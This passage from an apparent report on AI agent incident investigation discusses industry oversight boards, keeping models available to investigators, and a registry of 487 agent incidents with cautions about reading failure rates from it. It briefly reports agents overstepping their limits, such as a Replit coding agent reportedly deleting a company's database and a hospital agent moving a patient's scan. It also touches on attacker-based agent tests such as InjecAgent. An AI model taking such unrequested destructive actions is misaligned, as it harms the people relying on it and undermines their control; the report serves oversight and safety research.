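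Falco and colleagues prefer a separate oversight board for each industry, and accept that this means paying for more regulators. Their reasoning is also relevant to investigations. A medical body would understand why a hospital's agent should not have moved a patient's scan, but the same model might also run agents in banks and airlines, which would need to know about the fault. Investigations would probably work better if a central team that understands the models joined each industry's own investigators than if either worked alone.

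Any such board would need a rule requiring developers to keep the exact model, and a safe way to run it, until the investigators had finished. Airlines have a similar duty to keep the wreckage. METR could not run the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

### What incident collections can show

Some patterns are visible only when many failures are compared. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. They found 602 candidates, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

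| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| A system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a weakness responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |

The registry does not count how often people used the agents, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Of its 487 records, 184 involve harm, but this does not mean that agents cause harm 38 per cent of the time. Suppose one hospital agent has 20 recorded failures in 10 million completed tasks, and another has five in 1 million. The second failed more than twice as often, despite having fewer recorded failures.

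The way events become public can also create false patterns. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems included harm, compared with 8 per cent for assistants. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Real attacks or failures without an attacker account for 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems, but only 7 of the 83 about assistants. Most of the assistant records came from people who had found a weakness before it hurt anyone. NASA similarly warns that the pilots' reports it collects cannot show how often a problem occurs.

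The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case involved an attacker. An agent could do well on all of them and still delete a company's database while trying to follow an ordinary request, as a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly did in 2025. Test designers can use the registry's 92 failures without an attacker as real examples.

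Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, so they have an interest in what the registry contains. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the public sources also do not establish whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is marked unknown in every record. An investigator with legal powers could obtain such details.

Developers could supply the missing totals. Anthropic and AISI counted all the test runs they searched as well as the harmful ones, so both can calculate the rate of harmful runs in their own tests. A reporting law could require the number of runs along with the incidents, much as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive. The figures would have to separate tests from ordinary use, because a rate from hacking exercises with the safeguards off is a poor guide to how often an appointment agent will fail.
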